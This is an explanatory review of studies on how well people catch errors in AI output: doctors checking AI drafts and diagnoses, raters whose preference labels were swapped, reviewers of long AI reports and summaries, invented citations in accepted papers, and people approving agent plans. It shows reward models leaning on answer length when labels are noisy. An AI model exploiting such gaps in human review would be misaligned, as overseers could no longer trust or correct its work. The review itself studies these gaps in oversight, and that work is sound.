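A well-written argument can make a wrong answer look better even to people who know the subject. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible an answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some saw only the answer, and others also saw a short argument for it written by GPT-4o.

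The argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. It lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44, possibly because arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain. Both changes made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart:

| | Gap in rating between right and wrong answers, no argument | Gap with an argument for each answer |
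|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| General common sense | 1.94 | 1.05 |

People still rated the right answers higher on average, though the arguments made it harder to tell them from wrong ones. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference may be due to different participants. For social situations, the overall shift in ratings after a supporting argument was not quite significant (p = 0.069). Palta and colleagues did not compare models with and without preference training, and they measured plausibility ratings, not decisions to accept an answer.

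The result is still relevant to reviewing longer work, where an AI system usually explains its output. An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw if it shows the reasoning, but here, explanations that only argued for the answer made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Raters who defended a choice they had not made

Preference training assumes that people's choices between two answers reflect a real difference in quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

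Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

The 91% doesn't measure how often labels in real training data are wrong, because the experiment swapped the answers after participants chose, and a real system would have stored the original choice. Participants also no longer saw the two answers side by side, and some may have noticed the swap but not bothered to complain, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. The experiment does suggest that many of these preferences were weak. Participants' choices matched the labels in an existing dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

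To test how unreliable labels affect a reward model, Wu then randomly swapped some of the preferred and rejected answers in that dataset. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model's scores followed answer length more closely than before, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

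It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest difference in score left most of the signal intact, while choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. People's mistakes are probably most common in close comparisons, such as one between a correct answer and a wrong one that looks just as good. If so, the reward model learns least about correctness from the cases where reviewers most need help, and features such as length have more influence on its scores.

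## Doctors checking AI drafts and diagnoses that contain errors

Most of the people who checked AI output in the experiments so far were programmers, students or hired raters, and little depended on their judgments. Doctors have years of training in the subject they review, and an error they miss can injure a patient. They still missed many errors when researchers tested them, although in several experiments AI help made them more accurate on average.

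### Drafted replies to patients

Many clinics let patients message their doctors through a website called a patient portal. Some now use AI to draft the replies, which a doctor can send, edit or replace. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) had 20 primary care doctors handle 18 such messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a missed diabetic emergency in a child.

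In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. The average doctor missed the errors in 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a given flawed draft without any edits, so roughly a quarter must have edited it but left the error in. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

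The sample was small, and all the doctors worked in one hospital system. Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so the experiment does not show how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the diabetic emergency without a draft. This matters less for the misspelled medicine name, because a doctor writing from scratch would have had little reason to make that mistake.

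### An emergency that looked like a stomach bug

The child in the experiment had diabetic ketoacidosis. In this condition, the body has too little insulin to use sugar, so it burns fat instead and acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal without prompt treatment, but it often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach virus. According to Medical Economics, the child had textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave a generic response about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission.

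Every sentence in a draft like this can be true. Advice to rest and drink fluids, for example, would be sound for a child who did have a stomach virus, so a doctor who checks only whether each sentence is true will find nothing to correct. But the draft conflicts with the child's symptoms. A child dehydrated by a stomach virus usually passes less urine than normal, while one with ketoacidosis is typically very thirsty and passes a lot. If a parent mentions vomiting and frequent urination, a stomach virus explains only the vomiting. A diagnosis of diabetes in the child's record would be another warning, though for some children ketoacidosis is the first sign of the disease. A quick blood sugar test would usually tell the two illnesses apart.

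Doctors are most likely to notice a conflict between the patient's message and the draft if they read the message first and ask which dangerous illnesses could cause the symptoms. A doctor who reads the draft first already has an explanation in mind and may look only for signs that fit it.

### Wrong diagnoses mixed in with right ones

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could use or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also consult their usual reference works. For half of the doctors, the researchers had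 deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which recommendations each participant had received. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the choice of the most likely diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

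These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the recommendations were flawed. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the other three cases, and the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

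But the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of flawed advice. The trial also doesn't show whether the AI course made a difference, because everyone had taken it.

Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

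| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, but those results didn't predict how differently they would do when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

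### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have reached the same conclusion without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it also produced diagnoses, but the doctors did not see them.

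When the assistant displayed a wrong diagnosis, the doctor's first choice matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong diagnosis was hidden, the doctor's first choice still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), so the 57% alone would overstate how many mistakes came from the AI. The adjusted difference of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and its confidence interval runs from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more. Doctor and assistant may tend to make the same mistakes because both depend on the same conversation, and neither has information about a symptom the doctor never asks about.

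Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. On the easiest quarter of the cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. This pattern is partly an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if the unassisted doctors had done well on it, and some of those doctors may have been lucky.

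The result probably makes the assistant look somewhat better than it is. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, though they could in a real clinic, and the cases were deliberately difficult. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### How the average can improve while errors get through

The clearest figures come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctors gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and could then change their own. CORA's mistakes arose naturally rather than being planted by the researchers, and the invitation did not mention that some answers would be wrong.

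The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The published counts can be split by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors gave a wrong final answer in 61 of 92 decisions, or two thirds. The miss rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation was also two thirds. In 44 of the 61 decisions, the doctors had been wrong before they saw CORA's answer, and in the other 17 they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

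The average improved because CORA was usually right. If $p$ is the share of wrong AI answers, $g$ the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

Here $p$ was 12.5%, $g$ was 16.1 points and $l$ was 18.5 points, which gives the observed gain of 11.8 points. With the same $g$ and $l$, the AI would raise average accuracy if fewer than about 47% of its answers were wrong. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, so a poor result there is compatible with AI helping in a clinic where it is usually right.

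The formula counts all mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. A doctor who corrects ten minor errors but misses one child with ketoacidosis has improved average accuracy and may still have done more harm than good.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that answered each question twice without AI help, so some of the gain may come from thinking again. Doctors also had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they had something to compare it with, unlike a doctor who starts from a finished draft.

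The doctors' review also introduced errors. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help. They avoided 31 of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar limits in earlier trials. Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

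### Sources that seemed to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

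The passages came from real medical texts, unlike the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But a passage can discuss the right disease without showing that the answer is correct, and doctors did not reliably tell the difference. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for CORA's, so the doubt could explain both the rating and the change of mind.

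Checking the sources helped when CORA was right. Doctors who had been wrong adopted its correct answer in 77% of cases when they saw support for it in the passages, and in 34% when they did not. Removing the citations might therefore prevent some harmful changes of mind, but also many useful ones.

A warning tied to the individual case may do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation that combined the judgements of three AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

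The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. It may also overstate how much they help with errors that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models had a fair chance of disagreeing with them. If several models make the same mistake, the light may be green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Simulated cases and real practice

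No real patient could come to harm in these experiments, so they didn't test whether high stakes make doctors more careful. In a clinic, doctors can also phone the patient or order a test, and a pharmacist may notice a wrong medicine name. But the participants had some advantages too, such as the 12.5 minutes Qazi's doctors had for each case, probably more than a doctor with a full inbox will spend on a message.

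Errors were also more or less common depending on the experiment:

| Experiment | Share of AI output that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first ten images | 30% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% |
| Qazi's trial, flawed group | 50% |

The error rate in everyday use depends on what counts as an error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors flagged at least one error in 57 of 100 AI-drafted replies, using a broad list that included unclear wording and wrong office procedures. Errors as serious as a missed emergency are surely much rarer. If 2% of drafts contain one and doctors miss two thirds of them, about 13 of every 1,000 replies will go out with a serious error. Biro and colleagues suspected that doctors become less watchful when most drafts are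 fine, which would make the number higher.

Doctors may rely on drafts less in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. But researchers have mostly measured how much doctors changed the text, and Biro and colleagues' results show that a doctor can edit a draft without removing the error.

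The evidence is similarly thin for AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in connection with such notes, as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and these occur independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one. *From authoring to editing* (2026) points out that studies of these systems in use have measured time and workload but not whether doctors catch the errors.

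TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which an AI system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. Eleven doctors used the drafts in 57% of discharges. They rated 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm.

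The researchers concluded that doctors could identify the omissions during review. But the researchers learned of the omissions from that same review, so their count leaves out any that the doctors overlooked. The doctors' impressions were unreliable on at least one point the researchers could check. Nearly a third thought the drafts saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

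## Factual errors in long AI-written documents

Most of the AI output that doctors checked in these experiments was short enough to read in full. But AI systems also summarise whole books, and deep research agents search the web and write reports that can contain hundreds of claims. Reviewers rarely have time to check every claim.

A claim can conflict with the source it cites, with the facts, or with another claim in the same document. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that write financial research reports, describes a report that said the British competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a web page that seems never to have existed. A reviewer who checked only the facts would accept this claim.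 In these AI-written reports, 10% to 20% of the claims could not be verified from their citations.

Conflicts between pages are harder to notice, because each claim can look fine by itself. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial document in which growth in rail passenger numbers is 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a later table.

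### Why length makes errors harder to find

A report with 200 claims contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of claims that could conflict. Most pairs are unrelated, so nobody needs to compare them all, but a reviewer has to remember a number from page 2 to notice that a number on page 30 contradicts it.

Checking claims against outside sources takes even longer. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes in AI research reports, people needed about ten minutes for each checking task and earned $35 an hour. If each of 200 claims took that long, checking them all would take 33 hours and cost nearly $1,200.

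An obvious way to save time is to check a random sample. Suppose 4 of the 200 claims are false and the reviewer checks 20. The first false claim has 180 chances in 200 of falling outside the sample, the next has 179 in 199, and so on:

$$P(\text{no false claim in the sample}) = \frac{180 \times 179 \times 178 \times 177}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.65$$

So about two times in three, the reviewer will check a tenth of the report, find nothing wrong and approve it with all four errors. Larger samples give these results:

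| Claims checked | Chance that the sample contains no false claim | Chance that it contains all four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 150 | 0.4% | 31% |

The reviewer would have to check 105 of the 200 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one false claim, and 198 to have a 95% chance of including all four. Checking a sample can therefore show that a report has many false claims, but it is a poor way to find all the false claims in a report that has only a few.

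The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. If they recognise only 60%, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of 20 rises to 78%. Sampling is even worse at finding contradictions, because 20 claims form only 190 pairs, less than 1% of the pairs in the document.

### Checking a summary clause by clause

Research on how people should check long AI-written text predates deep research systems. For *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They then hired freelancers to check 120 summaries of about 200 words each, some written by AI models and some by people, against the original science-fiction stories or biomedical articles.

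Some reviewers gave each summary a single accuracy score. Others judged each clause right or wrong, and the score was the share they judged right. Reviewers who went clause by clause agreed more closely. On a 100-point scale, their scores for the same story summary had a standard deviation of 6.8, compared with 18.5 for reviewers who rated the whole summary. Clause-by-clause scores also varied less for the biomedical articles, but the difference was smaller.

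The clause-by-clause reviewers may have found different errors, because two people who each reject one clause in ten will give the same score even if they reject different clauses.

Krishna and colleagues also tested scoring summaries from a random half of their clauses. These scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as the full check did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but varied 30% to 40% more between reviewers. The researchers warned that sampling might not work for summaries with very few errors, though they said AI summaries at the time had plenty. Newer models make fewer errors, so this warning matters more now.

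In a separate test, they planted an error in 50 clauses, for instance by swapping a name or negating a statement, and left 50 others unchanged. Reviewers judged 93% of the clauses correctly, taking a median of 41 seconds per clause. Even if every mistake was on an altered clause, they missed only about 14% of the planted errors. Highlighting the relevant passages in the story did not make them more accurate.

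These reviewers had favourable conditions. The stories were about 5,000 words long, reviewers judged one clause at a time, and nearly all of those who answered a questionnaire said it was necessary to read the whole story first. The first five clauses still took almost two minutes each, probably because reviewers were getting to know the story.

### Reviewers who had already read the book

Reading the source first takes a long time when it is a whole book, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had recently read one or more of 26 new novels and other books for pleasure. Five AI models summarised each book, and one of them, GPT-4, also split all the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged whether each claim was faithful to the book and looked up passages as evidence.

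Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The checkers already knew the plot and spent about five minutes on each claim. They rated 69% of the weakest model's claims as faithful, compared with 91% for Claude 3 Opus, the best model. Only four or five of the 130 summaries had no errors (the paper gives both numbers).

Half of the clearly false claims required indirect reasoning to refute. One summary said that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, but in the book the father pays bribes to get him the job he wants. The book may not directly contradict such a claim, so a keyword search may not be enough to refute it.

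### Errors that are in no single claim

A summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true, like the drafted reply that missed a child's diabetic emergency. Checking a summary's claims one by one will not reveal what is missing.

Kim and colleagues found many such errors because they also asked readers to comment on each summary as a whole. These are the shares of summaries that drew each complaint, for the models with the fewest and the most complaints:

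| Complaint | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something important | 52% | 85% |
| Got the order of events wrong | 33% | 62% |
| Gave something too much emphasis | 19% | 46% |

Some models gave too much weight to the end of a book. These percentages are probably too low, because the readers commented on what came to mind and did not list every omission.

Someone who has not read the source can find some of these errors, but only if they make the text visibly incomplete or confusing. For *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, without the books, and marked whatever confused them. Marking each summary took about half an hour and cost $15. The proofreaders found 1,193 problems, most often omissions. In one case, "a mysterious man" introduced the hero to a doctrine, and the proofreader asked who he was.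 In another, the hero seemed to marry his brother to their mother.

This method cannot detect a false claim that fits the rest of the summary, or a subplot that the summary omits. It may even rank a fluent but inaccurate summary above a clumsy, accurate one. Chang and colleagues meant to measure only whether the summaries made sense. They did not estimate how many problems their proofreaders missed, because nobody had a complete list of them.

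### When the checkers disagree

A miss rate is measured against a list of real errors, and for long documents that list often comes from people who disagree with one another. Chang and colleagues' proofreaders agreed that about 80% of the problems others had marked were real.

Kim and colleagues had a second reader check 115 claims from two of the books. The two readers agreed on 91% of them, though they would often have agreed by chance because most claims were true. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

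If each verdict was either "right" or "wrong" and both readers rejected equally many claims, these two figures imply that each reader rejected about 15 of the 115 claims, and that about 10 of those were the same. If one reader's verdicts served as the ground truth, the other would have missed about a third of the errors. These numbers are only approximate because the real verdicts had four categories, including "partial support".

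Readers said they had most trouble with claims about themes or emotions and with claims that were only partly true. One reader rejected the claim that a character was torn between two motives, saying the character "doesn't make any real effort" to face his past, but another reader might well disagree. People can probably agree more easily about a wrong date. In He, Gu and colleagues' study, financial experts checking deliberately planted errors agreed with a kappa of 0.89.

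A test that leaves out disputed cases contains only clear errors, so it makes reviewers look better than they are. The experts in He, Gu and colleagues' study, for example, deleted any planted error that a reader could not infer from the document. If researchers keep the disputed cases, some apparent misses will be differences of opinion.

### Experts checking AI research reports

Deep research reports combine most of these difficulties. They make technical claims based on many sources, and checking a claim may mean reading several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could check such claims. Each expert had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. Each proposed six research questions, an AI system wrote a report on each question, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.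 The main test set had 15 reports, which at three per expert implies only about five experts.

The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. They hid claims with known answers among them. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained a planted error and 23 were true. The planted errors imitated mistakes the researchers had seen in real reports, such as citing a paper for something that is not in it, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full.

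Participants judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they reported high confidence. Since 84% of those claims were false, someone who rejected them all without reading them would have done much better.

The accuracy figure also implies that the experts missed between 28% and 47% of the false claims, provided that the researchers counted a verdict of "inconclusive" as catching a false claim. The experts got about 56 of the 143 claims wrong. If all of these errors were false claims they accepted, they missed 47% of the 120 false claims. At most 23 of the errors can have been rejections of true claims, so they accepted at least 33 false ones, or 28%.

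Huang and colleagues report that experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 20 hours per report, including later rounds. They do not say how the time spent on a claim affected accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts missed errors because they hurried or because they lacked specialist knowledge.

In the later rounds, AI systems gave verdicts with reasons, and the experts rechecked the claims where they disagreed with the AI. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. No group rechecked the claims without AI, so part of the gain may have come from the second look alone.

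Even then, about one verdict in eleven on the hidden claims was wrong. The final verdict was "unsupported" for 27% of the claims without planted errors, but the experts may have been wrong about one in eleven of these claims too. The 27% is also a poor estimate of the rate in whole reports, because the researchers deliberately chose risky claims.

### Searching a whole document for errors

Huang and colleagues gave their experts a list of claims to judge, but most reviewers get only the document and have to decide what to question. He, Gu and colleagues tested this kind of review with human-written financial documents, mostly Chinese, that averaged roughly 4,500 words. They used GPT-4o to plant about four errors in each, and two second-year finance students then reviewed 100 of the documents.

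| Type of planted error | Example | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A date of 31 April | 61% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge | Calling money from selling shares "debt financing" | 45% | 55% |
| Reasoning | A deadline for bids that falls after the day they are opened | 44% | 56% |

About 84% of the errors the students reported were real, and they missed far more errors than they wrongly flagged. They could have found most of the reasoning errors without outside sources, because these were contradictions or wrong sums within the document.

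With only two students, the results say little about professionals. Some misses may also be a matter of scoring. For AI models, the researchers counted an error as found only if the model also named the right type, and if they applied this rule to the students, a student who spotted an error but misclassified it got no credit. (Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in 257 conference papers to test AI reviewers on a similar task.)

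None of these experiments tested people on the same errors in a short and a long version of a document, and the longer texts also tended to be more technical. That length itself makes people miss errors is therefore plausible but not proven.

### What each way of checking cost

The methods differ in what they cost and in which errors they can find at all:

| Method | Reported cost | Main weakness |
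|---|---|---|
| One score for a whole summary (Krishna and colleagues) | Not reported | Reviewers' scores differ widely and do not show where the errors are |
| Judging every clause (Krishna and colleagues) | About 41 seconds per clause, plus reading the source | Cannot find omissions |
| Judging half of the clauses (Krishna and colleagues) | About half as many verdicts | Leaves errors in the other half |
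| Reading a summary without its source (Chang and colleagues) | $15 and 30 minutes per summary | Accepts false claims that fit the story |
| Judging claims with the book already read (Kim and colleagues) | $40 and about 2 hours per summary | Depends on finding people who know the source |
| Experts judging a sample of claims (Huang and colleagues) | About 20 hours per report, including later rounds | Missed 28% to 47% of planted errors when unaided |
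| Searching the whole document (He, Gu and colleagues) | Not reported | Missed 39% to 56% of planted errors |

The costs are not directly comparable because the documents differed so much. A reasonable approach to a long report would be to check the few claims that the decision depends on, check a random sample of the others, and ask someone who knows the subject what is missing. The random sample gives some idea of how reliable the unchecked claims are. Checking only the important claims isn't enough for this because an AI system may make more or fewer mistakes in them than in the others.

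### Invented references that passed peer review

Published papers provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A language model can cite a paper that does not exist. Unlike most errors in a long document, this one usually takes only a quick search to find, if the reviewer thinks to search.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI research. Its software flagged references it could not find, and its staff checked these by hand and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had reviewed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

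Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing, including their workshops, in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles of cited works with databases and flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers then searched for the suspicious references by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers:

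| Year | Papers examined | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |

Some of the references contained clues. One had an identifier ending in 12345, and another listed a 2024 paper as "anticipated for" a conference that had taken place long before the citing paper appeared.

In about two thirds of the 295 papers, the software had flagged only one or two references, so the invented ones were usually mixed in with genuine ones. The median paper cited 39 works. If one of 39 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has an 87% chance of missing it.

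The figures of 53 and 295 papers include only confirmed cases. Sakai and colleagues consider theirs a lower bound, because they checked only references to certain publications and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Extending GPTZero's rate to the 449 papers it did not scan would give an estimated total of about 58 papers. Language models also may not have invented all of the references. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may have copied wrong entries from search engines or reference managers, and they counted a reference as invented if it resembled a real paper but had at least two details wrong.

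These cases show that reviewers missed invented references, but calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many they caught. If reviewers had caught such references in another 50 papers and kept those papers out of NeurIPS, they would have missed about half of the affected papers, compared with all of them if they had caught none. Authors can also change a paper after acceptance, so some of the references may not have been in the version the reviewers read. Reviewers who concentrate on the methods and results may never look at the reference list, much as the programmers in Braz and colleagues' experiment overlooked security flaws when nobody had mentioned security.

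Invented references have also appeared in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions, and a colleague signed it without reading them. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the first two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Unlike a peer reviewer, the airline's lawyers had a strong reason to look up every case cited against their client. Counting invented citations in court filings would not give a miss rate, because the count would leave out those nobody noticed.

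## People approving plans before an AI agent carries them out

Some AI agents write out a plan before they book a trip or move money, so that the user can correct or stop them while mistakes are easy to fix. A reviewer with enough time can compare a summary with the book, or a claim with its source, but a reviewer of a plan has to predict what will happen, because nobody has taken the actions yet.

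### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this arrangement with 248 people recruited online. Each did six tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several years old. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed.

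One group of participants could only watch. A second could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A third could not touch the plan but could correct each action as the agent came to it, and a fourth could do both. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The second column of this table combines the two groups that could not edit, and the others show how often the agent's result was correct:

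| Task and plan | Trusted the plan | Only watched | Edited the plan | Corrected actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed) | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed) | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms (correct) | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight (correct) | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
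| Trip to Japan (correct) | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people who could not edit trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so they did not distinguish between the two (d' = 0). People who could edit did no better. Across all four groups, trust matched the plan's quality about half the time, as expected by chance.

He and colleagues graded the quality of the plans, and a flawed plan could still produce a correct result. The credit card plan usually did, so most people who trusted it were right about the result. But trust didn't follow the results either. Among people who only watched, trust ranged from 79% to 94% across the six tasks, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

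### A plan that left out a transaction

For the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In shortened form, the agent's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
   - Get the account number and password, log in, and confirm that it worked.
2. Carry out the currency transactions.
   - Buy euros: get the amount, buy the euros, and confirm the purchase.
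   - Sell dollars: get the amount, check the dollar balance, sell the dollars, and confirm the sale.

This agent took only one action for each main step. It logged in for step 1, bought the euros for step 2, and stopped. It never sold the dollars, although the plan included the sale and a check that it had gone through.

The plan includes everything in the request, so a reader can spot the flaw only by remembering the tutorial's rule of one action per step. Fixing it meant splitting step 2 into two steps. About one in nine participants who could edit the plan ended up with both trades, while none of those who could only correct actions did. They could see that the sale was missing, but the agent gave them no way to add a step.

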